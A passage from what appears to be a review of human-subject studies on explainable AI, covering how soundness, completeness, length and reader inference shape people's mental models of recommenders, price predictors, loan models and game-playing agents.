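The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of soundness. Kulesza and colleagues reported that as soundness increased, fewer people understood how the recommender chose artists. But the only low-soundness group had very complete explanations, while half of the people in the high-soundness groups had very incomplete ones. Suppose that only completeness affects understanding, and that everyone with the most complete explanations understands the process, half of the middle group does, and nobody with the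 least complete ones does. Understanding would then be 100% at low soundness and 50% at medium and high soundness, so soundness would look harmful even though it had no effect.

A group given explanations that were both simplified and incomplete would have helped with this, and would also have shown whether completeness still helps when soundness is low. Many commercial explanations are probably closest to this combination. The researchers gave the example of Pandora, a music service that described its recommendations in a single sentence.

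Only the song sheet was simplified in the full-but-simplified explanations. The list of inputs, the similar listeners and the overview were all accurate, and the overview described the real method for choosing artists, one of the things the researchers gave points for knowing. The group's good scores may mean that one misleading sheet does limited harm when several accurate ones come with it, so they aren't evidence that people can learn well from false explanations.

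However, the scoring rules may have lowered the scores of both the middle group and the full-but-simplified group. The researchers counted it as a mistake to say that the computer followed a single path through one decision tree. The middle group's song sheets showed roughly that, so someone who believed the sheet could lose a point for repeating it. The simplified song sheets never showed a combination of features, although mentioning a combination earned credit. This possibility makes the full-but-simplified group's second place more impressive and the middle group's poor result harder to interpret.

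Even a much larger study would have trouble ranking soundness against completeness, because it's impossible to say whether going from one feature to 100 trees is a bigger step than adding an overview and ten more listeners. Different steps could have changed which property seemed to matter more. The more useful result is that explanations high in both did best, which suggests that developers shouldn't simplify or shorten an explanation just because they assume people can't cope with it.

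The researchers also recommended making an explanation less sound, but keeping it complete, if users don't think a full and true one is worth their attention. That may be reasonable for a playlist, where a false belief means someone hears a few dull songs. A lender that took the same advice might give every applicant the income rule, which would be false for some of them.

### How later surveys describe the study

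Researchers often cite this experiment, and some make it sound stronger than it was. Mohseni and colleagues wrote that completeness had "a more significant effect" on understanding than soundness, although nobody had tested either effect for significance. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) correctly calls the study qualitative, but repeats the finding about completeness without mentioning the group sizes.

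Miller made a more serious mistake in his widely read survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), when he wrote that the researchers used simpler models to train the recommender "to give less correct recommendations". In fact, every participant got songs from the same method with 100 trees, and the simpler trees appeared only in the explanations. If the recommendations had been worse, people in the simplified group might have lost trust because they disliked the music, and the researchers would have learned little about explanations.

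Miller also wrote that the best mental models came at the expense of costs and benefits, but Kulesza and colleagues had described the balance of costs and benefits for the group with those models as "surprisingly good".

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the design by late 2026, perhaps partly because few researchers study these questions this way. Mueller and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and found few studies that looked at mental models directly, and most hadn't varied the quality of the explanations.

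The closest later experiment came partly from the same research group. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, started from design principles that Kulesza and colleagues had published in 2015. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course to watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four areas of a map, and the students predicted its choice before seeing what it did. One group received no explanation, another saw heatmaps of the agent's attention, a third saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent predicted it would gain or lose, and a fourth saw both the heatmaps and the bars.

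All the explanations were sound, so the experiment varied only completeness. People who saw both the heatmaps and the bars described the agent significantly better at the end than people who saw neither. The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which had learned to expect penalties for attacking its own side even when it was choosing to attack an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

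At three of the 14 decisions, however, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with none predicted best. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friends or enemies, then the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, called the combination "far from a panacea" because of the mental effort it required.

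This result, from a much larger sample, supports the 2013 finding that fuller explanations help people describe a system. It also shows why the choice of test matters. Kulesza and colleagues scored what people said about the recommender but never asked them to predict which songs it would choose. The group given complete and sound explanations might have predicted no better than the other groups.

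Other researchers have varied soundness alone. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people using a system that recognised activities in videos performed significantly worse and agreed with the system less when they got untruthful explanations than when they got accurate ones. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found a loss of trust similar to that in the simplified group. When a classifier was moderately accurate, explanations that misdescribed it lowered people's trust, while truer ones caused no significant loss. When a classifier was highly accurate, people reported the same trust whether its explanations were true or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were true.

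The evidence on fuller explanations is still mixed. In *Exploring the role of local and global explanations in recommender systems*, 30 computer-science researchers used a system that recommended research papers. They were better at suggesting improvements to the recommendations with both local and global explanations, but a global explanation alone was more helpful for finding the system's mistakes efficiently.

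Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. People preferred the detailed descriptions and felt they understood the system better with them, even though these took more mental effort. That feeling is weak evidence of a better mental model, as AuPair's untaught listeners showed.

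## When readers do not take in the added information

An applicant can learn from a true statement about the lender's model only if she takes it in. People can notice and remember only so much at once, and they often decide that reading further isn't worth the effort.

### Limits on memory and attention

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that it holds about seven items. An item can contain a lot if the person already knows it. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who sees only letters, but three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. A loan officer might remember "high income and low debt" as a single item, "can afford the repayments", while a first-time applicant has to remember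 both parts.

Because attention is limited, readers can miss information even when they don't have to remember it. For example, an applicant with the lender's letter in front of her can still overlook the sentence about savings.

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's outputs, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. Each case had only five features, but without an explanation, the students still considered only some of them. One decided that "vinegar taint" probably mattered and ignored the rest. When shown scores for how important each feature was to a prediction, some students looked only at the scores and ignored the wine's actual values. One student stopped using the scores because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

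The researchers then built a computer simulation of how people make these predictions. It gives each remembered case an activation, *A*, which falls with the time *t* since the person saw it:

A = −λ ln(t)

Here λ is the rate of forgetting. The simulation drops any case whose activation is below a threshold. It predicts from the remaining cases, giving more weight to recent ones and to those that resemble the new case, sometimes on only a few features. It matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models built to imitate those decisions.

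### Deciding whether to make the effort

Blackwell, in *First Steps in Programming* (2002), proposed the attention investment model to explain why people do or don't automate a task. Programming a heating system takes attention now but may save attention every day afterwards. According to the model, people weigh the attention that automating requires against the attention it is likely to save, and allow for the risk that the effort will achieve nothing or create more work. Someone who expects to save little may reasonably decide not to start.

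The same reasoning applies to reading an explanation. A refused loan applicant who plans to apply again has a good reason to study a page of rules, while one who has already borrowed elsewhere doesn't. But an applicant has to guess how useful the page will be before she reads it. If she is confident in a wrong belief about the model, she will expect to gain little from reading more, so she may skip the sentence that would have corrected her.

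When an explanation fails, readers may have been overloaded, or they may have seen no reason to read it. Shortening the explanation should help with the first problem but may do little for the second. In the 2013 music study, participants who concentrated on the complicated song sheets and neglected the overview could have had either problem.

### Seeing how a model sets a price

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, revised 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing exactly how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

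In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Most of them also saw a model's predictions, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features (bathrooms and square feet) or all eight. Some people saw how much each feature added to or took off the price, while others saw only the predicted price. The two versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments.

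After practising on ten apartments, participants saw 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Model | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
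| Two features, visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were much better at predicting its output than the other three groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, and their price estimates were no better. All four groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

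People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model could have calculated its predictions exactly, but on average they predicted them less accurately than people who couldn't see its workings. In a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, the average error was $26,000 for people who saw the eight-feature model's workings and $22,000 for those who didn't.

This is evidence against the assumption that people absorb the information they are given, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and they tested this group against the other three combined. Those three included the people who did well with two visible features, so the test doesn't establish that showing all eight was worse than hiding them.

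### Noticing when the model is wrong

The last two apartments in the test had too many bathrooms for their size. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction.

People who could see the model's workings were shown the $350,000 figure, which the researchers had expected to help them notice the mistake. Instead, these people stayed closer to the model's inflated price. Their estimates averaged about $1.43 million, compared with about $1.3 million from people who couldn't see the workings. The difference was small in the first experiment (about 0.2 standard deviations) and somewhat larger in the second (about 0.3).

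The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings were less accurate about its price too, and people with no model were the most accurate. Relying on a model made estimates worse for this apartment, although it had improved them for ordinary ones.

The information about bathrooms was useful to the researchers, who had used it to choose apartments that the model would overprice. But they were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

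In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, the researchers found no sign that seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Making their own estimates first may have led people to notice the bathrooms.

Another possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Someone who understood the model well would have guessed that it would predict too high a price, and seeing that guess could have raised their own estimate.

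The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step. Half the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and that they should take this into account. Everyone estimated prices for the same invented apartment and for an even smaller one:

| Model and warning | Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | Three bathrooms, 350 square feet |
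|---|---:|---:|
| Visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again corrected it less than people who didn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations for each apartment. With the warning, corrections did not differ significantly between the visible and hidden models. Anchoring on a guess can't explain the difference found here without the warning, because nobody had made a guess.

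Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the extra detail probably overloaded people's attention. That explanation is more convincing for eight visible features than for the two in this experiment, which add very little to read. Seeing a simple calculation may instead have made the price look justified, and the warning may have given people a reason to doubt it. Participants were also paid the same however accurate they were, so some may have decided not to look closely. Asking participants to think aloud might have distinguished these explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

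The warning helped regardless of which explanation is right, and it also lowered the estimates of people who couldn't see how the model worked. To use such a warning, a developer would first need a way to detect unusual cases, and the researchers suggested training a second model to do this.

### Which kinds of length cost the most?

A developer who has to shorten an explanation needs to know which parts take readers the most effort. Narayanan and colleagues studied this in 2018 using rules about which food and medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Lage, Chen and colleagues extended the work a year later in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

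In the 2018 experiments, people checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. The 2019 experiments also asked them to work out a recommendation themselves, and to decide whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The rules stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers estimated how many seconds each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
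|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time in all four columns. Extra lines added much less time in 2019 than in 2018, so the seconds per line are unlikely to apply to other explanations. Repetition added little time, and in 2019 its effect wasn't statistically significant.

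A new concept combined several conditions. In one example, an alien that was checking the news or coughing counted as "windy". People were slower when a concept had a name and its own definition than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time, by 12 to 15 seconds in 2018 and 8 to 13 seconds in 2019. The researchers had expected them to be faster.

This is consistent with Miller's point that grouping things saves memory. CIA is a useful group because people already know it, whereas nobody knew that coughing meant "windy". Participants also didn't need to memorise the rules, so a new name mainly gave them another line to find. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, a 2025 study, reports from its pilot tests a related problem, that when people can look back at a long text, the task may become finding information instead of understanding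 it.

The lender could run into the same difficulty if it wrote "approved if savings are high or you are in Category B" and defined Category B further down as high income and low debt. An applicant would probably find her answer faster if the lender wrote out both conditions in the rule itself.

The effects on accuracy were much weaker. In the 2018 study, longer rules about medicine made people less accurate, but rules with more new concepts made them more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that some kinds of difficulty may make people think more carefully. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but people were slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to produce a recommendation.

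These results come from people who had shown they could and would do the task. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. That left 452 of the 600 people recruited in 2018 and 367 of the 900 recruited in 2019. Many of the excluded people had apparently rushed through to get paid. The experiments therefore measure how much complexity hinders willing readers, but can't show how many ordinary readers would give up.

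### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, questioned the assumption that people prefer short rules. They separated two qualities that researchers often combine under "interpretability". One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

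In their mushroom data, rules of very different lengths can perform similarly. The single condition "smells foul" correctly identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms, while a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, identifies 2,192. Neither labels an edible mushroom in the data poisonous. The short rule is easier to apply, but someone might find the long one more convincing because it describes the mushroom more fully.

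The researchers collected 1,002 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible. The two rules applied to similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. The researchers measured the relationship between length and preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and the quality of life in cities (0.20). They showed no significant preference for longer or shorter rules about traffic deaths (0.05) or films (−0.01).

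Some people may have misread "and" as making a rule apply to more cases, since in everyday speech "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other. The researchers repeated the test with people who had passed questions about the word's logical meaning. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. These questions also excluded many more people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

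This is good evidence that length can make a rule more persuasive, but it is no evidence that length makes a rule easier to understand, because participants never had to apply the rules. If a lender added conditions to a refusal letter, applicants might accept it more readily but still be unable to work out what would get them approved.

Another experiment directly tested whether people use extra information. Participants saw rules about films, along with how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. One rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%), and another about 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is much more reliable because it comes from far more films. Participants' preferences were related to the percentages (0.24) but not significantly to the number of films (−0.08). They may not have noticed the number of films, or may have read it without realising why it mattered.

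Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggest that the reader's knowledge also matters. In one, by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller models easier when the subject was contact lenses. In another, by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave weights for all the features.

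### Is there a best amount of information?

Recent experiments haven't found that understanding rises as an explanation gets longer and then falls, as it should if there were one best amount. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared three levels of detail in explanations of recommendations for groups: none, text, and text with graphics. Neither people's test scores nor their ratings of their own understanding differed significantly between the levels. This gives no support to a best level in the middle, though it doesn't prove that detail has no effect. The 2019 rules about aliens had two, five or ten lines, and their length had no significant effect on accuracy either.

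Adding explanations doesn't always make a task feel more demanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used software that helps find good settings by choosing which to try next. They reported less mental demand once they had explanations, in any of three formats. With explanations in the form of rules, the average fell from 64.1 to 59.4 on a 100-point scale. Everyone first did a round without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

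The kind of information can matter more than the amount. In Rawshan and colleagues' study, students used importance scores in three different ways, one of which ignored the features' values. Other students saw feature attributions, which also showed whether each feature supported or opposed the prediction. Despite the extra information, these students all settled on the same sensible strategy of adding up the bars for each side. Many looked mainly at the largest bars and considered the smaller ones only when the result was close.

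How people reason also affects how much they gain from an explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, people predicted how a model would classify mushrooms. Those who checked one feature after another against a cut-off value were right 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 63.2% without one. Those who made a rough calculation gained less, scoring 64.6% with an explanation and 60.9% without. The kind of explanation each person saw may have partly influenced their strategy, so the difference may not be entirely due to the readers.

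When a fuller explanation improves understanding, some of the improvement may come from the extra time it takes. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), people learned about a board game from explanations with different content, and the average length of the conversations varied significantly between the groups. The researchers warned that these differences in length could explain differences in understanding. An experiment on the amount of information would also need to control how long people spend on the explanation.

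The evidence so far suggests that the effect depends on the task and the reader, so developers can't rely on one fixed length. Asking users what they want also has limits. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed 58 people about explanations of software and found that how well people knew an app was only weakly related to how much detail they wanted. Developers therefore can't assume that beginners want short explanations.

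## When readers infer more than an explanation says

Readers who understand a true explanation may still draw inferences beyond its scope. The example of the lender's hundred applicants shows that these inferences can make a mental model worse or better.

### Counting the cost of a wrong inference

The man with the false belief about income made one such inference when he took "the model approves everyone with high savings" to mean that it refuses everyone else. The lender told the refused applicant, who has low savings, high income and high debt, "With lower debt, you would have been approved." The man could read too much into this too. He might conclude that the model approves anyone with low debt, or he might keep his belief about income and conclude that approval requires both high income and low debt.

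The last four columns below show how many people in each group he would predict correctly under each rule:

| Savings, income, debt | Model's decision | High income | High savings | Low debt | High income and low debt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High, high, low | 15 approved | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| High, high, high | 5 approved | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| High, low, low | 5 approved | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
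| High, low, high | 5 approved | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, high, low | 30 approved | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Low, high, high | 10 refused | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low, low, low | 20 refused | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Low, low, high | 10 refused | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total correct** | | **80** | **70** | **70** | **85** |

The debt rule leaves him with 70 correct predictions, the same as the savings rule. It corrects his mistake about people like the refused applicant, but he now expects approval for 20 people who have neither savings nor income.

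If he requires both high income and low debt, he gets 85 right. He corrects his mistake about ten people but makes a new mistake about the five who have high debt, high savings and a high income. This rule also goes beyond the lender's statement, which doesn't imply that everyone needs low debt. So an unsupported and partly false inference can still improve someone's predictions.

The most careful reading leads to even more correct predictions. If he knows that the model uses only these three features, he can infer from the statement that, among people with low savings and high income, it refuses those with high debt and approves those with low debt. He already expected the approvals, so he would change only his prediction for the ten people with high debt and would get 90 right.

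### Why readers fill the gaps

Readers infer more than an explanation says partly because they treat it as conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect a speaker to be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant, and be clear. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) note in *Interpreting Interpretability* that social scientists recommend designing explanations around these four maxims. Listeners use these expectations to infer things the speaker hasn't said. If a teacher says that some of the class passed, parents conclude that some failed, because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so.

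The man who hears about high savings can reason in the same way and conclude that there is no other route to approval, since the lender would have mentioned it. The refused applicant, who is told about her debt, can conclude that debt matters most. Both conclusions would be sensible if a helpful loan officer had chosen the words. But a program that generates counterfactuals may only look for a small change that reverses the decision. It could just as well have picked her savings, and she can't tell that from the statement about debt.

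Readers also have everyday ideas about how anyone makes a decision, and *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to AI. Its example is a self-driving car with debris on its camera. The software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, the car goes too fast, and a bump sends it off the road into a wall. People understand such an event by separating what the driver believed (that the limit was 50), what influenced that belief (the debris), and anything that affected only the outcome (the bump). They also compare the event with what would have happened if, for example, the camera had been clean.

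Most explanations of models supply only some of these parts, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that readers guess the rest. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican". The highlight doesn't show which meaning of the word affected the label. One reader might think the country mattered, so that replacing the word with "Indian" would have made a difference. Another might think the type of food mattered, so that replacing it with "fish" would have. Similarly, if an explanation reports that a classifier detected whiskers in a picture of a cat, a reader would naturally assume they were the cat's, but the classifier might have mistaken long grass for whiskers.

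These examples show how readers could go wrong, but Jacovi and colleagues didn't test how often they do. Under their unusual definition of success, an explanation succeeds if it gives the reader a mental model that further observations of the AI don't contradict. By that standard, the man with the income rule understands the lender's model unless he comes across one of the 20 applicants he is wrong about, and he may never meet one.

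People might guess less if they noticed how little they knew. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
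2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own knowledge lower once they had tried to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, later described lay people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent.

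*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An applicant could make the same mistake after reading a counterfactual. She knows what to change and may feel that she also knows how the model decides.

### A test with perfectly sound explanations

If people believe something false after reading an explanation, the explanation may be at fault. Xuan and colleagues removed this possibility from their study of 200 people by using two models that they could explain exactly. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted contributions from seven features, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The other was a decision tree that used only three of these features. Each model classified people as having a high or low risk of a disease. The researchers assigned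 101 participants to the regression and 99 to the tree.

Everyone saw four explanations of their model, in random order:

- a bar chart of each feature's overall importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual for one person
- a printed copy of the model

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. The decision surface, for example, showed whether raising someone's glucose to 135 would change the prediction, but not whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features. The researchers had chosen the two features for each surface at random from those with any importance.

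| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Printed model | 50% | about 27% |

The 39% comes directly from the paper, and the other three figures in that column are estimates based on its regression coefficients. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, so for three of the explanations, people recognised missing information less often than they would have by guessing. They seem to have favoured a definite answer.

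"Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. If the estimates in the table are right, about 1.1 of those choices were correct and 0.8 were for statements they could have judged from the explanation. So participants chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the statements they couldn't judge and 19% of those they could. They barely distinguished between the two kinds of statement, and some who gave the right answer may have been confused.

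Xuan and colleagues concluded that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence is fairly weak. People recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often than those of the other explanations, and they found it harder to understand than the decision surface or the bar chart. But the printed model was the hardest to understand, and people weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easiest explanations. The study also compared only four explanations and tested each with different statements, so the statements themselves could have caused the differences.

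Participants who understood more of the stated information were neither significantly better nor significantly worse at recognising what was missing, so a developer can't assume that someone who reads an explanation correctly also knows its limits. Participants with a technical background scored better only on the stated information. More educated participants did somewhat better both at understanding what was stated and at recognising what was missing.

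People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For stated information, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, whichever explanation they saw. For missing information, however, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who correctly chose "cannot infer". This difference was significant for feature importance and the printed model, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual. It may arise partly because people who feel unsure are more likely to choose "cannot infer".

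The researchers suggested that confirmation bias led people to assume that any feature shown to affect a prediction must be the most important one. Grice's maxims would also explain the mistake. A reader who expects relevant information would assume that a map of two features shows the two that matter most, and wouldn't suspect that someone had picked them at random. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these two accounts.

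### Generalising from single cases

A local explanation can be correct about one borrower and still give readers a false idea of how the model treats others. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested what people learn about a whole model from local explanations. Their participants imagined lending money through a website where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. Like the music recommender, the AI combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents.

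Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured according to its SHAP value: red if the feature raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could load other requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 took part alone online. At several points, they rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and a 7 included knowing how features interacted.

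| When they rated themselves | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---:|---:|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made online participants feel that they understood the AI better, but by the end their average rating of their understanding was lower than before they had seen any explanation. On the test, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group averaged 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but they knew far less than people who understood the model well would know.

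The last fall in the ratings is hard to interpret, because a low score on a hard test could make anyone feel less competent. The fall after the writing task is better evidence of an illusion, because nobody had received a score yet. That fall was significant only in the supervised group, where 48% of people lowered their rating. Online participants spent 6.7 minutes on the task, compared with 10.9 in the supervised group, and may not have tried hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge.

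Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how they generalised. They noticed unusual cells and compared pairs of borrowers, then remembered their findings as short rules. One rule, "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", left out another feature, such as gender, that also affected the result. Some participants assumed that a feature's effect always went in the same direction, so if having two dependents raised the risk, having more would raise it further. When they found exceptions, they called the AI illogical. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

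Chromik and colleagues had expected something like this. In the table of loan requests, an interaction between features appeared only as a change in colours from one borrower to another. Someone who has learned the features' names and seen their effects in a few cases may feel familiar with the whole model. The results show that people overestimated their understanding. But the researchers didn't test a group that had seen only the model's predictions, so they couldn't tell whether the explanations made people's own predictions better or worse.

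Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could make a similar inference, from one decision to the goal behind it. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw moments from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

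People identified the agent's goal correctly 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a description of its expected future rewards, and 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action. With a heatmap of what influenced that action, they were right only 22.5% of the time, and the most popular answer for every goal was wrong. A heatmap of one move contains little information about a long-term goal, so people had to imagine why the highlighted areas influenced the agent's action.

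Participants' guesses partly reflected what they considered sensible. Of 400 answers based on the description of the next action, 144 were "survive", although each goal was correct 100 times. People who felt more confident about these answers were right less often. Participants couldn't answer "cannot tell", so a wrong choice alone doesn't show a false belief, but the confident wrong answers are more worrying.

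### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Most of the people in these studies were not experts, but in 2020 Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists. They observed 11 at a technology company, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each person used either a Python package for calculating SHAP values or a tool that displayed a generalized additive model, which is easy to draw because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

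The models predicted whether Americans in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000. Before training them, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The models learned that being 38 made a high income much more likely, and the charts correctly showed a spike at that age.

Only four of the 11 people questioned the spike. Another described it and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was sound, because the model did treat 38-year-olds differently. The mistake was to read a fact about the model as a fact about earnings. The researchers had planted or asked about six common problems of this kind, and the participants identified an average of 2.5. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

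Some participants also drew conclusions from the tool's popularity. One admitted they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed there must be a good reason for such a popular tool to show them.

In the survey, only 5.6% of people accurately described what the scores on the local explanation charts meant, and only 1.9% did so for the global ones. About half didn't understand the scores at all, often mistaking them for the model's predictions or the correct answers from the data. Many also expected the tools to do things no such tool could, such as automatically check a model for unfair outcomes.

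Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect. But they weren't significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

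People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and likewise found that experts used such tools more cautiously than novices did.

The 2020 study had no group without a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools did harm. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a group in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. People who received charts from the same kinds of tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as people who analysed the data and model without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem.

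The researchers' explanation was that people stop looking once they have a good enough answer. Their example was a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and the question is what would reverse that prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 wouldn't reverse it, because of the first-class ticket, but this answer seems right because the charts show that older people were less likely to survive. A reader who chooses it applies a true statement about the whole model to a case where it doesn't hold, which is the reverse of the mistake in the loan study.

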